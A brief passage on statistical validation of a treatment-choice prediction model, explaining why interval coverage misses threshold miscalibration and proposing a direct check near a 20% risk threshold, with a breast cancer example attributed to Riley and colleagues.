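The choice between the two drugs depends only on the chance of a response above 1.5, and checking an interval's coverage doesn't test that chance directly. A 90% interval can miss too often at the top and too rarely at the bottom and still contain 90% of the true values. A more direct check takes patients whose predicted chance is near the 20% threshold and counts how many have a response above 1.5. With 100 such patients, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If only one patient in 20 is that close to the threshold, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 patients.

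A check of this kind can reveal errors large enough to change treatment. Riley and colleagues present a validation of a breast cancer model in which patients with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence within five years had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. A patient who would accept further treatment only if their risk were at least 25% would have turned it down based on the model's estimate.
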